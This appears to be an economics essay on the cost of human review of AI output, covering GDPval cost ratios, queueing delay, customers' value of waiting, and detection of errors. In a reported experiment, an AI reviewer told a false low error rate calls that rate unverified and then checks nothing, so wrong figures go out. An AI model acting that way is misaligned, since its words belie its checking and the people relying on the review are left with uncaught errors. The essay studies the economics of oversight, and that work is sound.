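Suppose two firms use GPT-5 for GDPval tasks, and none of its drafts need redoing. The firm that reviews every draft spends about $87 a task, while the firm that delivers them without review spends $0.76. If the delivered work is equally good, the reviewing firm pays about 114 times as much for it.

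This is the worst case for review because the reviewers never find anything worth changing. GDPval did not measure the errors that reviewers miss or the cost of catastrophic mistakes, so it cannot show how much better the reviewed work would be in practice.

Even in this worst case, the competitive penalty is smaller than a factor of 114, because running the AI model and reviewing its output are only part of the cost of supplying a finished product or service. Both the reviewing firm and its unreviewed rival also have to find customers, maintain their computer systems, insure themselves against claims and pay for their capital. If these other costs came to $200 a task, the reviewing firm would spend about $287 and its rival about $201. The reviewing firm's costs would be 43% higher, which is a serious disadvantage.

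GDPval leaves out much of this work by design. Its instructions are precise, and it excludes tasks that require communication between people or the use of a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. In a real firm, someone would have to ask the client what was missing, which would add to both competitors' costs.

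The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to review. On a wider set of tests than GDPval, Artificial Analysis put the cost of GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 to $3.26 a task, depending on how much reasoning the model does. At $3.26, the ratio would fall from 114 to about 27, but the reviewing firm would still spend $86 more than its rival, so its position would not have improved.

The ratio would be a fair guide only if a product had almost no other costs. This could happen if customers stopped paying either firm and ran the model themselves.

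For most firms, review's share of total cost is the better measure because it takes the firm's other costs into account. Dividing the review cost by all other costs gives a slightly larger percentage, which is how much higher the firm's costs are than those of an otherwise identical rival without human review. Both measures leave out any savings from errors caught.

In the claims example, review costs $4.00 a claim, eight times the AI's $0.50. All costs other than review come to $40 a claim, assuming this figure includes overheads. Review is therefore 9% of the $44 total, and the reviewing firm's costs are 10% higher than its rival's.

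Suppose automation reduces the other costs from $40 to $10, while review still takes six minutes and costs the same. Review's share of the total rises to 29%, and the reviewing firm's costs are 40% higher than its rival's. Pessimists predict this change. To bring the share back to 9%, the firm would have to cut the cost of review to $1.00, which pays for only a minute and a half of a reviewer's time.

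The fall to $10 would require more than cheap AI. If the AI and its errors still cost $5 a claim, everything else would have to fall from $35 to $5. GDPval shows that AI can make drafting documents very cheap, but it has no data on sales, insurance or capital. Where those make up most of the cost, review's share will rise more slowly. Firms can check this by tracking review's share of their costs each year, and a rapid rise in an industry would fit the pessimists' view.

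### Common mistakes in the calculation

The average cost of a review differs from its marginal cost, which is what one more review adds to the firm's spending, but analysts often confuse the two. A claims reviewer who earns $40 an hour costs $320 for an eight-hour day and can check 80 claims in that time, for an average of $4.00 each. If only 60 claims arrive, the average cost rises to $5.33, but the next claim adds nothing to the wage bill. If 81 arrive, the last one requires overtime or a second reviewer.

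The marginal cost is the right figure for deciding whether to review one more claim today. Over several years the firm can change the number of reviewers, so the average cost is a better guide to whether it can afford the policy. A firm that cuts its reviews by a fifth will not save a fifth of the cost until it also reduces its reviewers' paid hours.

According to GDPval's summary statistics, half the tasks take five hours or less, although the mean is 9.5 hours and the longest takes 100. The average review cost of $86 may therefore not apply to a firm that handles only short tasks. The formula for repeated attempts also counts the full 109 minutes for every review, though Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that later reviews of the same task would probably be faster.

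Another mistake is to count the review of AI output but not the review of human work. GDPval acknowledges doing this, even though supervisors commonly check such work. If an expert's work also needed a 109-minute review, the human process would take 513 minutes instead of 404. The speedup from GPT-5 would then rise from 1.12 to 1.20 times, and the limit for a perfect model would rise from about 3.6 to 4.5 times.

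This correction matters to a firm deciding whether to replace its old process with AI, but it doesn't reduce the gap with a rival that skips review. If both firms used to check their employees' work and the rival has stopped, the rival saves the cost of checking.

Grading time may overstate or understate the time a working review takes. GDPval's graders had to compare at least two pieces of work and explain their choice in writing, while a reviewer in a firm usually has one draft. But the graders did not have to correct small faults or take responsibility for the result. If real reviews took half as long as grading, a perfect model would make the work 6.8 times faster, and the cost gap with the unreviewed rival would be $43 a task. If they took twice as long, a perfect model would make the work 1.8 times faster, GPT-5 with review would be slower than an expert alone, and the cost gap would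 be $172 a task.

The wage can also be wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues used the median wage for each occupation but note that their experienced experts would probably cost more. Firms that assign review to their most senior people should use those people's pay, including benefits.

### Sampled review and the review ratio

The calculations so far assume that a person checks every output. A firm that reviews only a sample can cut the cost of review almost in proportion to the share of outputs it skips. If the claims firm reviewed 10% of its claims at random, review would cost an average of $0.40 a claim, or about 1% of total cost. Even if the other costs fell to $10 a claim, the share would be about 4%.

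A random sample provides much less protection, since a 10% sample catches only a tenth of the errors that full review would catch. Its main use is to estimate how often the AI is wrong. Lijo gives a rule for when a firm has enough evidence to stop reviewing everything. For 95% confidence, the number of items that must pass an audit without an error is roughly 3 divided by the highest acceptable error rate. For an error rate of 1%, the firm would need about 300 correct claims in a row. At $4.00 each, the audit would cost $1,200, although it would have to be more careful than ordinary review, which misses 40% of the errors in this example.

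Lijo also ran a small experiment in which one AI model drafted financial briefs and a stronger one checked them. At the costs he specified, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong. About 67 correct drafts in a row would have ruled out an error rate that high, and the drafting model produced 140 without a natural error. Drafting and checking cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and the check corrected nothing. Human reviewers may behave differently, but the calculation of when to stop checking would be the same.

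Firms can also review the outputs most likely to be wrong instead of a random sample, if the AI's stated confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. Ahuja measured how well the tools' stated confidence separated correct answers from mistakes, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.63 when the tools cited their sources and stated a confidence, and 0.65 when they also checked their own work. For summaries of real investment fund documents it was only 0.52, so using confidence to choose which summaries to review would be little better than choosing at random.

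Analysts can also underestimate how much new work a person will have to inspect if they set the confidence cut-off after seeing which answers were wrong. For the simplest tools in Ahuja's study, doing so put the share to inspect at 37.5% instead of 100%.

Ahuja argues that the economic case for an AI tool depends on the review ratio, the cost of checking an output divided by the cost of producing it. Copying names and dates from a document into a form has a low ratio if a reviewer can quickly compare the two, so the tool can save money even if a person checks every entry. For work that requires judgement, a reviewer may have to think through the whole problem again, in which case the saving disappears.

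The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study tested four AI models, each set up in three ways, and found that accuracy varied widely, from 100% when the AI copied fixed details out of fund documents to about 80% when it checked whether account balances added up. But it did not measure the review ratio, because it did not time anyone checking the output or doing the work without AI. GDPval estimates the ratio at 27% in minutes or 24% in dollars, though it uses grading time in place of working review time.

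Review makes up 99% of the $87 that a reviewed draft costs in GDPval, so a rival that skips review can still undercut a firm with a low review ratio. The ratio helps a firm decide whether to adopt a tool, but once its competitors have adopted the same tool, review's share of total cost helps it judge its position.

Multiplying the review ratio by the share of output reviewed gives an estimate of the human time that remains. If 49% of the output is inspected, as in Ahuja, and a full review takes 27% of the time needed to do the work, as in GDPval, review would take about 13% of that time. At GPT-5's drafting speed, the maximum speedup would rise from 3.6 times to about 7 times. This estimate is probably optimistic, since a reviewer who checks half the statements in a document may still need to read all of it.

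## Review delay and customers' sensitivity to speed

A six-minute review can make a customer wait five hours. Most of that time is spent in a queue, and depends on how many reviewers the firm employs and how it divides the work among them. The firm also needs to estimate whether the wait drives customers away. Economists have measured how people respond to waiting at drive-through restaurants, a supermarket counter and a taxi service, but their results differ too much for a claims firm to use one without adjustment.

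### How six minutes become five hours

Claims do not arrive evenly. When several come in close together, the later ones have to wait, and the reviewer cannot make up for it with time that was idle an hour earlier. Suppose each reviewer in the claims example has a separate queue and claims arrive at random. In the standard model of such a queue:

Mean delay = touch time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of paid time that the reviewer spends reviewing, and the delay includes the review itself. The delay increases with utilisation, very steeply near 100%. The table applies the formula to a six-minute review at $40 an hour and values customers' waiting at the example's $0.20 an hour.

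| Utilisation | Mean delay | Paid labour per claim | Customers' cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes | $8.00 | $0.04 | $8.04 |
| 80% | 30 minutes | $5.00 | $0.10 | $5.10 |
| 90% | 1 hour | $4.44 | $0.20 | $4.64 |
| 95% | 2 hours | $4.21 | $0.40 | $4.61 |
| 98% | 5 hours | $4.08 | $1.00 | $5.08 |
| 99% | 10 hours | $4.04 | $2.00 | $6.04 |

The five hours in the example therefore imply that its reviewers are busy 98% of the time. If the number of claims rose by 1%, the delay would almost double, even with touch time and wages unchanged. A firm that measured its delay in a quiet month could badly misjudge the next month's delay.

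Delays also vary widely around the mean. In this model, one claim in ten takes at least 2.3 times as long as the average, or 11.5 hours at 98% utilisation. The formula assumes that touch times vary a great deal. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean delay at 98% would be about two and a half hours instead of five. The formula also assumes that reviewers work around the clock. With an eight-hour working day, many claims in a five-hour queue would wait overnight, which would add 16 hours to their recorded delay.

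### Paying for a shorter wait

A firm can shorten the delay by hiring more reviewers, who will then sometimes be idle. The $4.00 in the example covers only the minutes spent on claims. Including idle time, the firm pays $4.08 a claim at 98% utilisation, a difference small enough to ignore, but $5.00 at 80%. Moving from 98% to 80% costs the firm 92 cents a claim and saves customers four and a half hours, which they value at 90 cents.

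The two almost cancel out, but the total cost is lowest in between, at about 93% utilisation, where the mean delay is an hour and a half, labour costs $4.28 a claim and waiting costs $0.30. That total is about 50 cents a claim less than the firm and its customers together bear at 98%. The firm may still choose 98%, because it pays the wages while customers do the waiting, and their waiting costs it money only if they leave or demand a lower fee.

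Review delay becomes more expensive to reduce as it gets shorter. To keep the mean delay at five hours, a reviewer who receives 9.8 claims an hour must be able to check 10, which is a spare capacity of 0.2 claims an hour. Reducing the delay to half an hour would require a spare capacity of two claims an hour, and each further halving of the delay would double the spare capacity again. *Price Competition and the Impact of Service Attributes* (Pierson, 2012) uses the same relationship for restaurants: part of each outlet's costs is inversely proportional to its customers' waiting time.

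Labour cost and delay therefore both depend on how a firm staffs its reviews. Of two firms with the same six-minute review, one could report a labour cost of $4.08 and a delay of five hours, and the other $5.00 and half an hour. An analyst who combined the first firm's labour cost with the second firm's delay would describe a firm that could not exist with separate queues.

Sharing a queue can shorten the delay without adding labour. For ten reviewers at 98% utilisation, the standard model gives a mean delay of about 34 minutes with one common queue, compared with five hours when each has a separate queue. The delay falls because no claim waits behind a difficult case while another reviewer is free.

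However, people may work differently when they share a queue. Wang and Zhou's *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time* used a natural experiment at supermarket checkouts to examine two possible effects. Workers might slow down because no queue is their own responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing, or they might compete and speed up. If sharing made reviewers who are busy 98% of the time just over 2% slower, their queue would grow without limit.

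Some review time does not delay the customer because another step takes longer. Suppose an insurer pays all its approved claims in one batch each evening. A claim that the AI decides at 9 a.m. and a person approves at 2 p.m. is paid at the same time as it would have been without review. If the AI decides at 3 p.m. and the person approves the claim after the batch has gone out, the customer is paid a day later. The critical path is the sequence of steps that determines when a process finishes, and only review on that path delays the result. A firm can take some review off the path by doing it during another step, such as checking the policy terms while a builder estimates the cost of repairs.

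### When AI produces more to review

AI can also lengthen the queue by producing more work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

In the queueing formula, doubling the load can give reviewers more work than they can handle. If each reviewer had been busy 80% of the time, each would now receive 96 minutes of work every hour. The firm would have to hire more people, shorten each review or let some items through without one.

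In the software company's records from before the surge, a tenth of the requests that received written comments from a reviewer took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to completion. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all completed requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell. He and colleagues attribute this recovery to the company bypassing careful human review for more requests, since the reviews themselves had not returned to their earlier speed. A manager who saw only the overall figure could have concluded that the reviewers had caught up.

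Requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer between the first human review and completion than other requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also waited about 15% longer for that first review. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so extra rework probably does not explain the difference. The labelled requests may have been harder changes, though. The company's data contain no release dates, so it is unclear whether its customers received any feature later.

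Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models what happens when the number of reviewers is fixed in the short run and the volume of work rises:

Share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κ* × *G*), up to a maximum of 1

Here *m* is the share of checking that machines can do, *V* is the available human capacity, *κ* is the human effort each item needs and *G* is the number of items. If machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% of the work gets checked. If the number of items then doubles, the share of work that gets checked falls to 40%.

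The formula roughly fits the software company if "checked" means a review with a written comment, because the share of requests that received such a comment fell by nearly half as each reviewer's load doubled.

An organisation can also keep reviewing everything but put less into each review. Gan examined ICLR, a machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. Each submission has continued to receive about four reviews since 2021, but reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers have become less confident. Measuring only coverage and delay may therefore miss a change in the review itself.

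### How researchers put a price on waiting

Researchers estimate the cost of delay by studying customers who had to choose between paying more and waiting longer. *How Much Is a Reduction of Your Customers' Wait Worth?* (Allon, Federgruen and Pierson, 2011) does this for drive-through hamburger restaurants in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Pierson describes the method and data in full.

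The study covered 388 outlets of six chains. The researchers telephoned each outlet for the price of a burger, small fries and a small drink. They took each chain's average waiting time from a trade magazine's national survey, in which the averages ranged from 173 seconds at Wendy's to 269 at White Castle. They used census data for the number of people living or working in each of 1,343 small areas, and a mapping program to measure the distance from each area to every outlet.

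The model gives each outlet a score for each group of customers:

Score = 0.014 × number of the chain's outlets − 0.82 × miles − 0.49 × dollars − 0.024 × seconds of waiting + chance

The number of outlets is a proxy for how good customers think the chain is. The chance term allows for individual tastes, so people in the same place do not all choose the same restaurant. Customers can also eat elsewhere, and that option has its own score. An outlet's share of customers is *e* raised to its score (without the chance term), divided by the sum of the same quantity for every option. This is a logit model, a common way to turn differences in price and quality into market shares.

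The value of time is the waiting-time coefficient divided by the price coefficient (0.0237 / 0.492). One more second of waiting lowers the score as much as a price increase of about five cents, for meals that typically cost between $2.25 and $6. This values customers' time at about $173 an hour, nearly ten times the average wage at the time. Even at the ends of the two coefficients' statistical ranges that give the lowest value, a second is worth about four cents.

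The researchers did not have the restaurants' sales, so they inferred them. They assumed that each outlet had set its most profitable price, given its competitors' prices, and searched for coefficients that made the observed prices fit this assumption. They reasoned that an outlet has to charge close to its costs if its customers care a lot about price, and can charge more if they care less.

Pierson used the estimated model to simulate what would happen if one chain cut its average wait by seven seconds and all the outlets then adjusted their prices. When McDonald's made the cut, its share of the six chains' sales rose from 59.5% to 62.5%, and its sales rose by more than a tenth. Dairy Queen, with ten outlets, gained less than a tenth of a percentage point from the same cut. Over 90% of McDonald's new customers would otherwise have bought nothing from any of the six chains. When all six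 cut their waits by seven seconds, their relative shares barely changed, but together they attracted 15.8% of potential customers instead of 14.2%.

For human review, this means that a firm can lose customers to delay even if no rival gains them, because people may stop using the service. It also means that a firm's market share depends on how much slower it is than its competitors, so a five-hour delay would do little harm to its share if its competitors also took five hours.

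The five-cent estimate is less certain than its narrow statistical range suggests. The waiting times are averages for six chains, so anything else that makes people prefer the faster chains could look like a dislike of waiting. The model uses the number of outlets to allow for this, which is a crude adjustment. In the preferred version of the model, three of the 20 runs of the fitting procedure implied that customers liked waiting, and Pierson left those runs out of the average. However, the model's estimate of how many people buy hamburgers from these chains agreed closely with a separate study of eating habits, and the estimated value of waiting changed little when McDonald's was removed from the data.

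Data on individual choices gave a much lower value. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. When someone requests a ride, the app prompts several nearby drivers to bid. The passenger sees each bid's price, expected wait, car and driver rating, and can accept one bid or refuse them all. The data covered 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids, including the bids passengers turned down.

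Passengers valued their time at $13.21 an hour on average. The most time-sensitive quarter valued it about 3.5 times as highly as the least sensitive quarter. Demand was four to ten times as responsive to a 1% change in price as to a 1% change in waiting time. That comparison can mislead, because 1% of a typical six-minute wait is less than four seconds. If an AI decides a claim in five minutes and review adds five hours, the total wait is about 60 times as long as without review, which is far outside the range of these data.

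In *Measuring the Effect of Queues on Customer Purchases*, Lu, Musalem and colleagues (2013) photographed the delicatessen counter of a Latin American supermarket every half hour for about seven months and matched the photographs to purchases by 13,103 loyalty-card holders. A moderately longer queue reduced sales about as much as a 5% price increase. Shoppers responded mainly to the number of people in line and much less to the number of staff serving them, even though both affect the wait. Merging several lines into one could therefore lose sales, because the single line looks longer. Reviewers who share a queue do not face this risk, because an insurer sending a claim to a reviewing firm does not see the line.

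A claims firm's raw records could make delay look harmless, because its longest delays will tend to come in its busiest months. The same problem arose in the supermarket study. At 8 p.m. on weekends the average queue was about ten people, and 34% of shoppers bought from the counter. At 4 p.m. on weekdays the queue was about two people, and 28% did. Popular hours cause queues, but the raw figures make it look as if queues attract customers. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the same shoppers on different visits and allowing for the day and hour.

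An experiment avoids the problem. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) used field experiments with the ride-hailing company Lyft to measure the value of time. The claims firm could move a random selection of insurers to the front of its queue for a year and see whether they renewed at a higher rate than the rest.

What customers pay for faster service is also evidence of how much delay costs them. Buchholz and colleagues note that Lyft gives a discount to passengers who are willing to wait, and that Uber has a priority option. AI suppliers can set similar prices for faster and slower processing. Suppose one charged the claims firm $0.50 for an immediate decision and $0.25 for the same decision within 24 hours. If the firm chose the slower option, we could infer that a day's delay on that job cost it less than 25 cents, or about a cent an hour. Paying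 the full price would show only that the delay would have cost it at least 25 cents, and possibly far more.

Such prices are weak evidence about the average customer, because buyers send their least urgent work to the slow option. The discount may also reflect the supplier's savings from using computers that would otherwise be idle. The claims firm could run a closer test by offering insurers both an immediate unreviewed decision and a reviewed one a few hours later. Their choices would depend on how much they value both speed and review, so the firm would also have to vary the two prices to separate these effects.

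### Whether the estimates apply to other products

The next table shows the effect of replacing the example's $0.20 an hour with the value for taxi passengers or drive-through customers. The last three columns assume that queues are separate and that, for each value, the firm chooses the number of reviewers that minimises the combined cost of labour and waiting.

| Value of an hour | Cost of a five-hour delay | Best utilisation | Mean delay | Labour and waiting per claim |
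|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 (example) | $1.00 | 93% | 91 minutes | $4.59 |
| $13.21 (taxi passengers) | $66 | 64% | 16 minutes | $9.92 |
| $173 (drive-through customers) | $867 | 32% | 9 minutes | $38 |

A waiting cost of $867 on a $50 fee is absurd. The drive-through estimate comes from chains whose average waits differed by about a minute and a half, and the data don't support extending it to five hours. Drive-through customers are also hungry and stuck in their cars. Pierson found that they minded a second in the queue at least three times as much as a second spent driving to the restaurant, so even the same person values time differently in different situations.

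The table also shows that a firm would not keep a five-hour delay if its customers valued an hour at $13.21. It could hire more reviewers, which would raise labour from $4.08 to $6.30 a claim but cut the combined cost of labour and delay from about $70 to $9.92. Multiplying the delay at one firm by the value of time in another market will often overstate the penalty, because it ignores this response. Impatient customers do make review more expensive, but by much less than the multiplication suggests.

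Customers may not notice a short delay. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by Hui and Tse in which queue length significantly affected people's opinion of the service when the wait was long but not when it was short. A claimant who checks for a decision the next morning cannot tell whether it arrived after five minutes or five hours. If customers don't notice short delays, a constant value per hour would overstate the cost of short delays and might understate the cost of long ones.

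Seconds sometimes matter to customers for a practical reason. Share prices can move while an order waits, so a slow broker can cost its customers money. In 2002 the online broker Ameritrade promised to carry out share trades within 10 seconds or waive its commission. Pierson reports that Ameritrade's market share rose and that most of its large competitors responded with even more ambitious promises. A five-hour delay for human review would be unacceptable in that business, even if the reviewer needed only a few minutes.

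A business buyer usually has less reason to care about each minute than a person in a queue. The insurer's employees do not stop work while a claim is under review, and the insurer may earn a cent or so of interest by paying later. Delay costs the insurer money when claimants call to ask what is happening or switch insurers. The example's $0.20 an hour would be about right if a five-hour delay led one claimant in ten to make a phone call that cost the insurer $10 to handle. An insurer could check this by comparing how often claimants call about fast and slow claims, which would be better evidence than any figure from a restaurant.

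Contracts between businesses often set a limit on delay instead of a penalty that rises gradually with it. Call-centre contracts, for example, may require that 95% of callers wait less than two minutes. Suppose an insurer required a firm to process 95% of claims within 24 hours. In the simple queueing model, a firm at 98% utilisation would average five hours per claim and miss the limit on fewer than 1% of claims, so it would easily comply. At 99% it would average ten hours, miss the limit on about 9% of claims and break the contract. The insurer might not care if the average rose from one hour to five, but it would care a great deal if it then rose to ten.

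Customers' reactions to a delay depend on whether they expected it as well as on its length. Lu and colleagues describe a study of airline delays by Forbes, which found that the effect of delays on complaints depended on what passengers expected, and a survey by Taylor, in which delays made passengers uncertain and angry and lowered their opinion of the service. A firm that promises a decision by the next day and keeps its promise may therefore lose fewer customers than one that usually answers in an hour but sometimes takes a day. An analyst cannot tell these two firms apart using only averages from their review logs.

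Customers' expectations can also change when a faster competitor appears. Lu and colleagues mention research by Campbell and Frei, who found that waiting times at bank branches affected whether customers stayed, and that customers' sensitivity to waiting varied partly with the competition a branch faced. Insurers that accept a five-hour delay while every claims firm has one may object once a rival without human review answers in minutes. A firm that measured insurers' tolerance for delay before the rival arrived could underestimate its losses.

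None of these findings transfers easily to buyers that are software. A program choosing between claims services could compare response times to the millisecond, so a delay too short for a person to notice might still lose the order. But a program can also work on thousands of other claims while it waits, and its owner may not care when any particular answer arrives. How much a delay matters depends mainly on whether later work has to wait for the answer. If an automated process needed 20 reviewed decisions one after another, a five-hour delay on each would add 100 hours. If ten reviewers shared a queue at the same staffing level, the total delay would be about 11 hours. It could be much shorter still if the process could request all 20 decisions at once.

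## The value of errors that reviewers catch

A firm that has people review its AI's decisions lets fewer mistakes through than a rival that doesn't, and what this saves can shrink the competitive penalty or turn it into an advantage. The saving depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch and who pays for the errors they miss. In several experiments, reviewers caught fewer than half of the errors they were shown.

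### The net value of a review

The net value of reviewing one decision is:

Net value = (*e* × *d* × *L*) − ((1 − *e*) × *f* × *F*) − *R*

Here *e* is the error rate, *d* is the detection rate and *L* is the cost of an uncaught error. The middle term covers the damage reviewers do, where *f* is the share of correct decisions they overturn and *F* is the cost of each of those mistakes. *R* is the review cost.

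In the claims example, review saves $2.70 in errors per claim and costs $4.00. Reviewers never overturn a correct decision, so the net value is −$1.30 per claim. The break-even error cost is *R* / (*e* × *d*), or $222.

Wrongly overturning even a small share of correct claims makes a large difference, because there are 32 correct claims for every wrong one. Suppose reviewers wrongly overturned one correct claim in 200, and each of these mistakes also cost $150. That would add 73 cents a claim, raising the net cost to $2.03 and the break-even error cost to $304. If they overturned 1.9% of correct claims, they would create as many errors as they removed.

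The break-even error cost also rises as the AI improves. With the same reviewers and an error rate of 1% instead of 3%, it would be $667.

Lijo uses a similar figure to judge AI assistance, dividing the minutes it saves by the extra errors it causes. He applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants did a task that the researchers knew GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. On that task, the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

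### Who pays for an uncaught error

The $150 in the example is what an error costs the claims firm, perhaps in refunds and rework. The insurer and the person who made the claim may lose more. Suppose the full loss is $400, including the firm's $150. If the firm bore all of it, review would save it $7.20 a claim, a net gain of $3.20.

Review therefore has a private cost of $1.30 a claim and a social benefit of $3.20. The $4.50 difference is the saving that goes to people other than the firm. Delay, at the example's $0.20 an hour, would reduce the social benefit by $1.00, to $2.20. A firm that drops review in this situation is responding sensibly to its own costs but making its customers worse off.

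Liability rules can change the firm's decision by changing its share of the loss. The firm now pays 37.5% of the $400 loss, and review would break even if the firm paid 56%. The rule has to cover the rival too. If both firms paid for the whole loss, the rival would expect to pay $12.00 a claim for its errors. The reviewing firm would pay $4.80 for errors and $4.00 for review, so it would have a cost advantage of $3.20 a claim.

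A right to compensation has less effect if few people use it. If only 40% of those harmed claimed their $400, the firm would expect to pay $160 per error and would still lose money on review. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems*, a secondary source, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans use. Patients appealed 11.5% of denials and won 80.7% of those appeals, so the plans had to reverse about 9% of all denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But even if the denials that nobody appealed were wrong only a quarter as often as the appealed ones, the plans would have left more wrong denials in place than they reversed.

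Some errors benefit the company that makes them. An insurer that refuses a valid claim keeps the money unless someone challenges the refusal, so a reviewer who corrects the mistake costs the insurer money. Such an insurer might prefer a claims firm whose reviewers look only for overpayments. A larger loss to the claimant would not make reviewing these refusals more profitable unless the claimant could recover that loss from the insurer.

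### How long a reviewer should check

The net-value formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but reviewers can choose how long to look. Lijo, whose paper is a single-author preprint, models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is:

Chance of finding it = 1 − exp(−*t* / *k*)

Here *k* is the average time it takes to find an error. An error that the reviewer finds takes *r* minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs *c* minutes of somebody's time later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. As the reviewer keeps looking, it becomes less likely that an undiscovered error remains, and the next minute saves less. The reviewer should stop when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to:

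Threshold = *k* / (*c* − *r*)

Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above this threshold, in which case the best checking time is *k* × ln(error rate / threshold).

In Lijo's illustration, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to fix once found, and 600 minutes to fix if it gets through, which gives a threshold of 0.85%. The table shows what a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate should do.

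| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts with an error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Until the AI's error rate falls below the threshold, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, because the reviewer responds by checking less. The finished work improves if errors become easier to find or more expensive to miss. If having the AI cite its sources halved the time needed to find an error, about half as many errors would get through.

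The table also shows that a low detection rate can be sensible. The rate falls from 92% to 15% because the AI improves, but a manager who saw the fall might blame careless reviewers.

The same model applies to the claims firm. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors in six minutes would need about 6.5 minutes to find an error on average. At $40 an hour, the firm's $150 loss equals 225 minutes of reviewer time. If we ignore repair time, the threshold is 2.9%, barely below the AI's 3% error rate, and the best check lasts about 12 seconds. With the full loss of $400, the threshold falls to 1.1% and the best check lasts 6.6 minutes. The firm's six-minute review is close to the best length for everyone affected, but much longer than the length that would maximize the firm's own profits.

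Some reviews are very short. Economy for Everyone reports that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds per case in a system the insurer Cigna used to deny claims in batches.

Lijo's model also shows how much time is lost when reviewers trust the AI too much. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, which saves 11.5 minutes, but 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Correcting the extra errors takes an average of 45 minutes per draft, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft.

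Too much distrust does less harm than too much trust. In the same example, a reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten wastes about seven minutes per draft.

Some of these results depend on the model's assumptions. When Lijo used other curves for how detection rises with time, the share of errors that got through changed as the AI improved, but too much trust still never made the work both faster and better. The model also leaves out cases where reviewers wrongly overturn a decision, and it assumes that checking can begin at once, whereas a claims reviewer has to open and read the file before finding anything.

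### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model in the experiment on financial briefs that he also used to decide when checking could stop. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each uncaught error as ten hours.

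When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup caught far more errors than the average later one, and Lijo's formula fitted the results somewhat better than a straight line.

He then told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. It checked more when errors were more common, but in 96% of the 120 reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews, while at 10% and above it always checked every line. The experiment therefore supports the prediction of Lijo's formula that checking increases with the error rate, but contradicts its prediction that the increase is gradual.

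Lijo tested misplaced trust on 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%. When he told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the stated time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft but let through errors worth 135 minutes.

The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it opened a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only when it didn't look. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included the warning, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

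These results are weak evidence about people. The experiment involved one AI model, which had its costs written into its instructions and didn't get tired or bored. The experiment also couldn't test detection when errors are rare, because none of the drafts in the 2% group contained an error. Research on visual search by Wolfe and colleagues, which Lijo cites, found that people often miss rare items.

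### How many errors people catch

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in human review. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

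People improved on the AI's results when they were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and made them worse when they were less accurate. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they were 69% accurate, so human involvement raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate. Together they reached 90%, which cut the error rate from 27% to 10%.

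The claims example assumes an AI that is right 97% of the time. Few people could match that unaided, so reviewers who catch 60% of its errors and never overturn a correct decision would be unusually good. They might manage it if they had information the AI lacked, such as from a phone call with the claimant.

Newer evidence has not changed the average result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this could reflect other differences between the experiments. The researchers checked only small samples of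 the agents' work themselves.

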